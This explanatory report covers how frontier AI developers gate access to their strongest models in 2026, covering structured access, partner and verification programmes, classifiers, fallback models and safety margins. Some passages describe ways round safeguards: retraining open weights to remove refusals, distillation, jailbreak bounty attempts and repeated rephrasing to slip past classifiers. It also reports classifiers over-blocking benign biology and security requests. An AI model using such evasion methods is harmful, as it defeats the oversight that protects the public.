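# Access conditions and the use of AI models beyond restricted partners

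## What access to an AI model means

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers called weights. A computer with enough memory can load the file, take in some text (the prompt) and compute a reply (the output). Most people who use AI never handle this file. They send prompts over the internet to a company that runs the model, and the company decides who may send prompts, which requests to block and what to record. A government may also forbid the company to serve a user, and a user may not trust the company's model with confidential work.

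These terms matter most for the most capable models, some of which developers released first to selected organisations in 2026. In April of that year, the American AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) called this decision a reasonable trade-off in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

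### Holding the weights and sending a prompt

People who can only send prompts to a model depend on the developer each time they use it, but anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge or consent.

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) traced this difference to software being both information and a tool. A model is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and it also does useful work when run on the right computer. Until then, AI researchers had mostly debated which information (models, code and methods) to publish. Shevlane argued that a developer can let people use the tool in limited ways while keeping the file, an arrangement called structured access. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which approved users could reach only over the internet, was an early example.

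Holding back information is a clumsy way to control use. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce any text. Users who found a substitute online could use the model without restriction, and others could not use it at all, so withholding the code could not limit the model to polite conversation. A developer also cannot take back a published file that proves more dangerous than expected, or stop the first recipients from sharing it.

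Structured access in Shevlane's sense needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. They can be built into the software, as when training leaves out a dangerous skill, or into the procedures around it, as when a developer vets its customers. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from altering the model, or building their own copy, to escape the use controls. A developer who publishes the weights gives up control over modification and soon loses the use controls too, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Hosting the model is safer, but users can still collect its outputs and train a new model on them, a practice known as distillation. This is one reason developers cap the number of prompts per user.

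One objection is that controlling access in this way gives a few companies a great deal of power. Shevlane answers that publishing a model lets each person use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it. Wide distribution may not help people with little power either, since many AI tools, such as software for monitoring employees, mostly serve people who already have authority. This is a decent argument against assuming that open release equalises power, but a much weaker one for leaving the decisions to the company. Shevlane accepts this and suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Anthropic's practice in 2026 goes partway towards this, since it consults the US government about widening access to its strongest models but runs the access programmes itself.

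### One prompt, from account to log

A developer that hosts a model can intervene at several points, and a single prompt passes through all of them. Suppose a security engineer at a hospital software firm wants to know whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in the firm's own code, and asks Claude Fable 5, a public model that Anthropic launched in June 2026.

Users send prompts through an account. Firms that use Anthropic's developer console divide their account into workspaces, and special permissions are attached to those workspaces. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that Anthropic issues a grant to an organisation it has approved, and the organisation must then assign the grant to particular workspaces. An engineer in a workspace without the grant can't use the special permissions, even though the firm has passed every check.

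The conditions also depend on the platform. The firm can send prompts directly to Anthropic through its API (the interface one program uses to call another), or it can buy the same model through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. A customer on Google Cloud has to link its project before applying for extra cybersecurity permissions, while Anthropic requires an additional set of enterprise safeguards for customers on Bedrock.

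Next, separate automated systems called classifiers check the request for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the next model down, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice of the switch. The engineer's question could well trigger this switch even though it is legitimate, because an attacker would word it in much the same way.

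Anthropic requires a copy of each exchange with Fable 5 and models of similar capability to be stored for 30 days on every platform. This applies even to business customers who previously had zero data retention, an agreement that the company stores nothing after processing. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic holds the copy for customers who connect directly, while copies for Bedrock and Google Cloud customers stay in the customer's environment with that provider. A small group of approved reviewers may read an exchange only if it is flagged for potential serious harm or the customer requests it in writing, and each reading is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Copies are deleted automatically after 30 days, except in rare cases such as a safety investigation.

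With downloaded weights, the engineer's prompt goes straight to the firm's own computer, which returns the answer. The firm can add a login, a filter or a log, but nobody requires it to.

### Four arrangements

Developers combine these controls in different ways, and four combinations cover most of what they do.

Under **restricted partner access**, a developer lets only organisations it has selected send prompts to a model. Project Glasswing began this way. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June 2026, each had to meet security requirements first (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

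Under **verified access**, anyone who meets published criteria can apply and, after a check, use capabilities that remain closed to the public. Companies often call this "trusted access". Anthropic runs a program of this kind, the Cyber Verification Program, in which classifiers block less for qualifying security professionals so that they can do work, such as malware analysis, that the standard safeguards may interrupt.

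**General availability** means any ordinary customer in a supported country can use the model with its standard safeguards on. Fable 5 is generally available.

In an **open-weight release**, the developer publishes the weights for download and no longer controls each use. Meta released Llama 3.1 this way, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did the same with DeepSeek v3.

The boundary between restricted and verified access is the least clear of these. In principle, developers invite users to restricted access, while users apply for verified access. However, a single model can move from one to the other. Mythos 5 went first to the Glasswing partners. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for its successor.

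An older scheme helps to place the four. Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels:

1. Fully closed, like Google's image generator Imagen, which nobody outside the company could use.
2. Gradual or staged, like OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which came out in four sizes over nine months of 2019.
3. Hosted behind a simple interface, like the image generator Midjourney.
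4. Available through the cloud or an API, like the original GPT-3.
5. Downloadable, with some components, such as the training data, held back.
6. Fully open, like the BigScience community's language model BLOOM, with every component public.

Outside research gets easier as one goes down the list and control gets harder.

Open-weight release corresponds to the downloadable level, or to the fully open one if the developer publishes everything else as well. The other three arrangements are at the hosted and API levels. They differ in whether the developer admits selected users (gated access) or everyone (public access), a choice that Solaiman treats separately from the levels. Gating works fairly well on a hosted model because the developer can withdraw access later, although users can still share a password or a screen. It is unreliable on a downloadable model because any recipient can send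 the file to someone else. Weights can also leak before their planned release. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days in.

### Availability and access

The gradient describes what a developer makes available. Two years later, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argued that availability is only the starting condition, and that people had been using "release" and "access" interchangeably. A component is available once someone outside the company is allowed to have it, but access depends on whether that person can use it, which the paper examines under three headings.

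Resourcing covers hardware and money. Anyone may download the largest version of Llama 3.1, but the graphics processors needed to run it cost at least $200,000 in early 2025. Most academic groups therefore could not afford to run it on their own machines, even though the model was available to them.

Technical usability covers the means of using the model (a chat window, an API, and the option to train it further) and the skill they require. It also includes what the paper calls personal eligibility, such as limits by age or country.

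Utility depends on whether the model's features suit the person using it. Llama 3.1's documentation lists eight languages, while DeepSeek v3's lists dozens, including Swahili. Someone who works in Swahili may therefore get more from DeepSeek v3, even though both models are equally free to download.

Solaiman and colleagues applied the headings to the same two open-weight models and to two closed ones, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that similar considerations came up for all four. A closed model with a cheap, well-designed interface can reach far more people than an open one that needs a rack of processors. It also reaches more malicious people, including those with no technical skill. The researchers count this as a drawback of access but still think access should be considered.

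The framework predates Glasswing, and parts of it are dated. It covers data logging mainly as a privacy concern with APIs, and vetting mainly as a difficulty in choosing outside researchers. In 2026, either could determine whether a bank or hospital uses a model at all.

### Using a model and using its riskiest capabilities

"Access to the model" can mean access to the underlying model or to a version with particular safeguards, and the June 2026 launch separated the two. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic gave them different names because their safeguards differ. It released Fable 5 to the public with the full set of safeguards and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners with some of them lifted.

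Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observed that Anthropic had moved from admitting a handful of organisations to releasing a public version of the model in less than three months. But the public did not gain the capability that had made Anthropic hold the model back. In its evaluations, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on offensive security skills such as writing exploits, whereas the public version, Fable 5, performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers kept passing such work to that older model.

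This hardly matters for most people. More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions in Anthropic's early data involved no switch to Opus 4.8, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed essentially as Mythos 5 would. But the switches are spread very unevenly among users. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones, because it preferred releasing early with overly broad safeguards to releasing later with precise ones. A biochemist might therefore be switched on almost every request, while a novelist might never be.

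A public version with safeguards lets more people use the model while withholding its riskiest capabilities. The developer can also restore access to those capabilities one field at a time. For example, Anthropic planned to give a small number of biology researchers Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still on.

Conversely, people can benefit from a restricted capability without being able to prompt the model. From August 2026, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security. They choose a repository, and the product returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour comes from users who can steer the model directly, and that a customer who receives only a patch cannot ask for an attack.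 This goes a step further than Shevlane's idea of letting people use a model without giving them its file, because the customer doesn't use the model directly either.

### A simple count of users

Each condition on a prompt loses some of the people who would have liked to send one. A simple way to keep track of them is to treat use as a series of shares:

U = N × e × p × t × r

N is the number of would-be users, and U is the number who end up using the model for the work they intended. The share of would-be users who are eligible is e, and p is the share of eligible users who apply and pass the checks. Then t is the share of that group that accepts the audit and supply terms (logging, review, and the choice of supplier and platform), and r is the share of those who accept whose work the safeguards allow.

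Take 10,000 security teams that want to use a gated model. Every number in this example is invented.

| Step | Share | Teams left | Share with acceptable logging terms | Teams left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be users (N) | | 10,000 | | 10,000 |
| Eligible (e) | 0.4 | 4,000 | 0.4 | 4,000 |
| Apply and pass (p) | 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| Accept the terms (t) | 0.6 | 1,200 | 0.9 | 1,800 |
| Safeguards allow the work (r) | 0.9 | 1,080 | 0.9 | 1,620 |

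Only about one team in nine gets through, although no single step looks especially harsh. If the developer finds logging terms that more teams will accept, and t rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the total rises by half without any change in who may apply or what the model will do. Anthropic has been trying something similar. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced enterprise safeguards that, by the company's account, protect customers as well as zero data retention would, while still letting it police malicious use.

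The formula separates the steps at which users can drop out, but it does not predict how many users there will be. Each share is a fraction of only the teams that passed the previous step. If a survey found that 60% of all security teams accept logging, that figure could not be used for t, because the teams that apply may well mind logging less than the rest.

Changing one share can also change another. Suppose the developer doubles eligibility to 0.8, but only a quarter of the newly eligible teams apply and pass, compared with half of the original ones. The average p falls to 0.375 and, with t back at 0.6, the total is again 1,620, so doubling the number of eligible teams has raised use by only half. A share can also drop to zero suddenly. Three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both under a US export control directive, which reduced e, and therefore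 the total, to zero.

The value of r depends heavily on whose work N includes. For Fable 5 at launch, r would have been high among novelists and low among biochemists, so a single figure for all users would have described neither group well. U also leaves out some people who benefit. For example, a company that fixes its code with Claude Security gets the findings of Mythos 5 without prompting the model.

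## Who may send prompts

In the count of users above, the shares e and p stand for a series of checks. Under verified access, a user has to be eligible, apply, prove who they are, secure their account and be approved. An administrator then has to turn on access, and the user may still need to ask for it in each request. Outsiders see much less of the process under restricted partner access.

In the earlier example, Fable 5 passed the security engineer's question about exploits to a weaker model. The engineer's hospital software firm now wants permission to do this kind of work with a stronger one. In early 2026, the firm would have needed Anthropic to select it for Project Glasswing, but by the end of the year it could apply for permission.

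### Selection by the developer

Anthropic chose Glasswing partners by how much damage an attack on their software could do. When it added about 150 organisations in June 2026, it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and from industries that the first group had mostly missed, such as power, water and healthcare. Many were vendors whose code runs inside many other organisations, so even a fairly small company could have 100 million people depending on it. Anthropic did not explain how it made the estimate, so outsiders could not use it to work out whether they qualified.

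Anthropic did not itemise the new partners' security requirements in June. In October, however, it moved Glasswing members into the top tier of a new programme and published what applicants to that tier need:

- multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) of a kind that phishing cannot defeat
- replacement of API keys, the secret codes that programs use to log in, at least every seven days
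- accounts on the company's own domain, with single sign-on
- managed devices that the organisation controls, with malware protection
- limits on outbound network connections
- background checks on staff

Existing members kept their old terms for the models they already used, so the June requirements may have been lighter. Such requirements are meant to keep an attacker who breaks into a partner's laptop from using the model as freely as the partner does.

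Choosing partners individually lets a developer begin where the stakes are highest and examine each organisation closely, but it doesn't scale well. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber capabilities. If that means 200,000, the 200 or so organisations in Glasswing were about one in a thousand of those.

If a developer publishes its access criteria, applicants can prepare and outsiders can judge whether the rules are fair. But attackers can also use the criteria to prepare a plausible application, so the developer has to rely more on evidence that is hard to fake.

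### Anthropic's verification programmes

On October 6, 2026, Anthropic opened most of this process to applicants. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that Anthropic had merged Glasswing with its existing Cyber Verification Program, which had covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. The new version of the program has three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The tiers differ in the work they allow and in what an applicant must show. The entry rules below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

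| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Security teams and independent researchers | Teams that attack systems with the owner's permission | Teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
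| Security controls | Multi-factor authentication, seven-day API keys | The full list above, except single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices | The full list above |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Most applicants, including most operators of critical infrastructure, belong in Defense Access. An individual needs a paid plan, a physical government photo ID and a phone with a camera, since Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and only an owner or administrator may submit its application.

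Red Team Access requires evidence that the applicant does this work. A firm that sells penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) needs only one credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm with no such credential must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and provide a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's in-house team needs proof of a wider security programme, such as a current security certificate or a scheme, running for at least a year, that pays people who report bugs. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

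These rules favour firms with a track record. A six-month-old company of excellent testers would fail the small-firm test, although a single CVE credit would get it past this step. That requirement seems fairly easy for a competent firm to meet, and the firm can at least see what is required.

Anthropic can check some of the security controls directly. In its developer console, for example, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. For others, such as background checks, it relies on the applicant's word.

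Specialized Access still works much as Glasswing did. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government. Applicants must describe the work they cannot do with Red Team Access, and running a power grid is not enough to qualify. Applicants who request a high tier but qualify for a lower one get the lower tier while the review continues, and those who are refused can reapply after seven days.

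Anthropic has published less about who qualifies in biology. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs researchers to a Life Sciences Verification Program. In August 2026 the company was still setting up such a programme with the US government and had just enrolled the first participants, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. Other biologists and chemists could not use the strongest model for their own subject and had to stay on the Opus models, even if they won some of the credits, worth up to $50,000 a project, that Anthropic was offering to scientists.

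OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity, an organisational affiliation and authority to apply on behalf of the proposed users. Their research purpose must also fit their institution's mission. A biologist without an institution would struggle to meet these terms, but OpenAI admits individuals to its cybersecurity programme. Perhaps the programmes differ because independent researchers find a good share of software bugs, while few people do serious biology outside an institution.

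### Daybreak from application to request

OpenAI began its cybersecurity programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published in April, argues that the risk of a request depends on who sends it as well as on what the model can do, so better evidence about the user can justify a more permissive model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting models to verifying people.

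Daybreak has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches, and Red is for authorised attacks and advanced vulnerability research. Organisations can apply for either. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI notes that some have access to Red as an exception.

An individual must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and be in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. Their account must also meet security requirements before they can start identity verification. They must turn on a setting that OpenAI originally offered to people at high risk of account takeover. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* mentions journalists, elected officials and political dissidents. For Daybreak, at least one of the user's sign-in methods must be a physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard.

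Such a key is a small device that stores a secret number and never reveals it. At login, the website sends a new challenge, the device signs it with the secret, and the website checks the signature. The signature works only for the real site, so a fake login page that tricks the user gets nothing it can reuse. During registration, OpenAI also requires the key to provide signed information about the device's model, to confirm that the hardware is certified. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, because the secret might be copied to another device.

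The identity check establishes once who the user is. The key then makes it likely that the same person is logging in each time, so someone who steals an approved researcher's password cannot use the researcher's permissions. The key does not stop a researcher from misusing the access or lending the key to someone else.

The deadline for existing users is October 1, 2026, according to OpenAI's current help page. *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, by Yubico, a company that sells security keys, gave the date as September 1 when OpenAI announced the rule. OpenAI probably postponed the deadline by a month.

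Users can also lose their approval for the programme if they turn off the security setting or no longer have a qualifying key on the account. They then have to verify their identity again and may not be readmitted. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may permanently lose the account itself.

In an organisation, any employee can start an application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. One approval covers both the API and OpenAI's own apps, ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Buying a large contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor fits poorly with the company's stated preference for clear, objective criteria, since two honest reviewers could easily disagree about it.

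Daybreak is off by default, even after approval. For use through the API, an owner of the organisation has to turn it on for a particular project, which is a division of the account with its own keys. Someone who owns only the project can't do this, and no one can turn it on for the default project that every organisation starts with. OpenAI allows Daybreak only for internal security work, and a firm's customer traffic is presumably most likely to be in the default project.

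The last step is to request the tier. In the Codex app, the user turns on a switch that is also off by default. Through the API, the program must name the tier in a special field. A GPT-6.1 Terra request without that field, for instance, gets the standard safeguards, even if the firm and the project have full approval.

OpenAI adds more conditions for GPT-6 Cyber, its most tightly held cybersecurity model. The organisation must already have Red, win a separate approval for this one model and pass a check of its security setup. OpenAI also keeps an allowlist of network addresses for the organisation, so a stolen API key shouldn't work from the thief's own computer. For the hospital software firm's engineer to get one answer from GPT-6 Cyber through the API, all of the following have to be true:

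1. OpenAI has approved the firm for Red.
2. OpenAI has approved the firm for GPT-6 Cyber and verified its security setup.
3. An owner has turned Red on for a project other than the default one.
4. The request uses that project's key.
5. It comes from an address on the allowlist.
6. It names both the model and the tier.

The engineer gets the answer only if all of these are true. The first two involve a judgement about the firm, and the rest are settings, where an approved user is likely to get stuck by accident.

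### Limits that customers add

Several of those settings belong to the customer, who can use them to keep most employees away from the riskiest capabilities. The arrangement can be written as an overlap of sets:

A = V ∩ C ∩ R

The access a user gets, A, is the overlap of three sets: V, what the vendor has approved for the organisation; C, what the organisation's administrators have turned on for a given role or project; and R, what the request selects. Each layer can therefore narrow access but cannot widen it beyond what the other two allow.

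Under OpenAI's rules, Blue approval alone leaves the standard safeguards on for the model GPT-6 Astra, but an employee with only Blue turned on can get looser ones if the employer has Red. This fits the formula, though it looks like an exception, because the employer already had this permission in V. Still, an administrator who hands out Blue would be wrong to assume that it means the same thing everywhere.

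Anthropic suggests that large organisations grant access by need, with Red Team Access for penetration testers, Defense Access for the rest of the security team and some developers, and neither for everyone else. It suggests a separate workspace or role for each type of access. This isn't possible on Anthropic's smaller Team plans, because approval applies to every user.

Firms can also exceed the caps on users without realising it, because every administrator of the organisation takes up a seat in the developer console. If a firm has 60 penetration testers and 20 other people as administrators, it uses 80 seats when the limit is 75, and every workspace loses its special access until the firm gets back under the limit. A company that gives out administrator rights freely may have to restrict them before it can use the programme properly.

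All the controls described so far are in use, except for a few scheduled changes. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant authentication and will no longer allow long-lived API keys. The enterprise safeguards that Anthropic introduced in September are not yet generally available. OpenAI hopes to validate trustworthy users mostly by automated signals, but that is further off. The company checks individuals' identities automatically but still reviews each request for access, and in April it described full automation as something to work towards.

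### Countries and owners

Some users are ineligible whatever evidence they provide. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and people in unsupported regions can use ordinary ChatGPT but cannot get approval. Yubico reported that OpenAI was also tightening access for high-risk entities and jurisdictions when it introduced the hardware keys.

A company's ownership can matter more than its location. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies controlled by owners in unsupported regions, such as China, from all its services. The rule covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those regions. A software company in Singapore, where Anthropic offers its services, is therefore ineligible if a Chinese parent owns 60% of it. Anthropic was concerned that a government could force the parent to hand over data or cooperate with intelligence services,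 and a subsidiary abroad would offer a way around a ban based only on location.

The cybersecurity programme also considers factors that are harder to quantify. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed reasons why an organisation might not get access. One was its legal environment, including the risk that someone diverts the capabilities or compels the organisation to share them. Another was its customers, as Anthropic is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement clients, who may use defensive tools for other purposes. This could exclude a respectable American defence contractor, so access does not depend only on whether an organisation is from a friendly country.

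The ownership rule is predictable, and a company can check in an afternoon whether it applies. It is also crude, because it treats a harmless game studio with a Chinese parent the same as a state laboratory. Anthropic can distinguish the two using the programme's broader factors, but applicants cannot know how it will weigh them. Governments can also add their own limits, as the US did in June 2026 when it restricted access based on nationality.

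### Mistakes at the gate

Checks of this kind can fail by admitting the wrong people or by refusing the right ones, and Daybreak has examples of both.

In 2026, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised, called the fault its own error and told those users to apply again under the current rules. OpenAI didn't say how many accounts were affected, or whether their holders were ineligible or had never completed a valid check. The distinction matters because giving strangers access with loosened safeguards could be a security problem, whereas incomplete paperwork from genuine researchers would be a nuisance.

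People who are refused have little recourse. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Some refusals have nothing to do with trustworthiness. For example, two models of security key made by TrustKey don't currently qualify. Anthropic excludes most customers on Amazon Bedrock because that platform doesn't yet support human review of flagged activity, so a hospital software firm might get access through one cloud provider but not another.

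A high refusal count would be poor evidence that the check was catching malicious applicants, because honest applicants presumably vastly outnumber them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 out of 10,000 applicants are malicious, and that the check stops 90% of them but also wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones. It lets through 5 malicious applicants and turns away about 500 honest ones, so more than nine in ten refusals are mistakes. A developer might reasonably accept those mistakes if one malicious user could do enough harm.

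### The "kingmaker" complaint

Selective access gives Anthropic and OpenAI a lot of influence over the cybersecurity industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that competitive advantage in cybersecurity used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. By then, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Axios also pointed out that selective access benefits the two companies commercially, since they can sell their most alarming capabilities while keeping them away from most potential attackers.

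In April, two months before the article, OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that identity checks and objective criteria should determine access instead. That is a good answer to the charge of picking favourites, as long as the criteria are objective. They mostly seem to be for Blue, but OpenAI still decides access to GPT-6 Cyber organisation by organisation.

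Anthropic's case rested more on necessity. In June, it said that it lacked safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level cyber skills to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had them. It also expected other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and argued that the most important defenders therefore needed a head start. If both claims were right, somebody had to choose who got access first. That does not mean Anthropic should have made the choice, though it did consult the US government.

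The complaint was strongest in June, when Anthropic had no formal application process for Mythos and no date for one. The October programme resolves much of it for ordinary defenders, including individuals, but does less for companies that sell security products. In August, Anthropic was working with selected partners to build Mythos 5 into their tools, but as of early December it was not yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model. A start-up with such a product can use Mythos to secure its own code but can't sell the product.

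Axios suggested watching whether approved users would find flaws and build products that nobody else could match. There is some evidence on the flaws. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Claims Journal, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher because it surveyed only a limited number of partners. The model was clearly useful to the partners, but many of them are among the world's largest software organisations and would have found plenty of bugs with any good model. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much of an edge they gained over competitors without access.

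### How many people get through

The best figures are for Glasswing, which began with roughly 50 partners and, by Axios' count, had admitted more than 200 companies and governments by June. These figures are for organisations, and the number of people inside them who sent prompts could be far higher.

Far fewer figures are available for the programmes that accept applications. OpenAI said in April that it planned to scale up to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Neither company's programme documentation gives the number of applicants, approvals or active users, and nor does Anthropic's page on access to Mythos for life scientists. The clearest sign of demand is Anthropic's note that reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than the two-week target because so many organisations have applied.

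## How safeguards differ between public and approved users

A member of the public and an approved security team can send the same prompt to the same model and get different answers. Anthropic charges them the same price. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and $40 per million output tokens. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the two models still differ only in their safeguards, mainly those for biology and cybersecurity. In the count of users, this difference affects r, the share of users whose work the safeguards allow.

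### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic trains Fable to decline some dangerous requests, runs classifiers alongside it, and reviews past use for patterns of misuse. The classifiers are separate from the model, so Anthropic can relax them for one customer and keep them on for another without retraining anything.

The refusals are trained into the weights, so Mythos presumably has them too. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as the company's less capable Opus 5. Approved users therefore get a model that has fewer external blocks but still refuses some requests.

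Anthropic still loosens safeguards separately for each field. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, life scientists in its verification programme get Mythos 5.1 with only the biology safeguards loosened, so a biologist and a penetration tester who both use Mythos could have different requests blocked.

### From request to answer

For a user of the public model, a request goes through these steps:

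1. The classifiers screen the request, and they also screen what Fable writes in reply.
2. They compare it with what they learned in training. For biology, Anthropic wrote a set of rules about which content to allow, produced training examples from the rules, and trained the classifier on those.
3. If the request looks clearly safe, Fable answers it.
4. If not, the classifiers stop Fable from answering. In the Claude apps, an Opus model then answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

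Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the June launch, notes that the API has no automatic fallback by default, so developers have to set one up themselves. A program without one gets a refusal instead, which might stop a long automated job.

The fallback model also depends on the subject. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, although Opus 5.5 is available. Anthropic probably chose older models because a fallback has to be fairly weak in the restricted field. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, higher than Mythos 5.1's 61.7%. If the whole range keeps improving, the fallback could end up far behind the model the customer chose.

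### The safety margin

Many questions in security and biology are dual-use, meaning the same answer could help a defender or an attacker. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A drug developer or a poisoner could ask about those compounds.

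Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) places requests on a spectrum from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with ambiguous ones in between. The classifiers block the harmful and ambiguous requests. They also block a band of requests just on the benign side, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic sets the boundary knowing that the requests in this margin are very likely harmless.

The margin allows for classifier mistakes. A boundary drawn exactly where harm begins would let through some harmful requests that look slightly safer than they are. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unblock only one narrow behaviour, and with a wide margin that behaviour may well be something harmless that Anthropic was blocking as a precaution.

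Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model, because it wanted to release the model to everyone. The connection between the two is easiest to see with numbers. Let M be the number of harmful requests that people send and m the share that the classifiers miss. The number of harmful answers is then:

H = M × m

All the figures below are invented. Vetted users send 5 harmful requests, and the public sends 1,000 harmful requests and 99,000 harmless ones.

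| Who can use the model | Harmful requests (M) | Share missed (m) | Harmful answers (H) | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users, no classifiers | 5 | 100% | 5 | 0 |
| The public, narrow margin | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 1,980 (2%) |
| The public, wide margin | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 19,800 (20%) |

With the wide margin, the developer can open the model to the public and still expect no more harmful answers than it got from vetted users. But the wide margin blocks 17,820 more harmless requests than the narrow one, or about 400 for each harmful answer it prevents. That could be worthwhile if a harmful answer might help someone attack a power grid, but a bad trade if it might help someone send spam.

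The example leaves out attackers who keep trying. Someone who sends 1,000 variations of a request has a good chance of getting at least one past a classifier that misses 0.5% of them. This is one reason developers also look for patterns across requests.

Anthropic's tests suggest that the classifiers on Fable 5 miss very little. When Anthropic set them to block requests without a fallback, Fable made no progress on a group of cybersecurity tasks, although nobody tried to evade the safeguards in that test. In a bug bounty, which pays people for finding faults, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to evade the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would make the model behave as if it had none. However, Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

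### What the margin costs users

Under 5% of Fable 5 sessions had a fallback at launch. This figure includes cases in which the classifiers correctly triggered the fallback, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) pointed out, so it is not a false-positive rate.

A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK read the figure as a false-positive rate of about 5%, but reported that legitimate security prompts triggered the fallback far more often in testing. Even routine terms like "CVE" frequently triggered it. Both findings could be true, because if 5% of users worked in security and the classifiers interrupted every one of their sessions, the overall rate would still be only 5%.

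Biologists were worse off because Fable 5 passed most of their questions to Opus at launch. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months.

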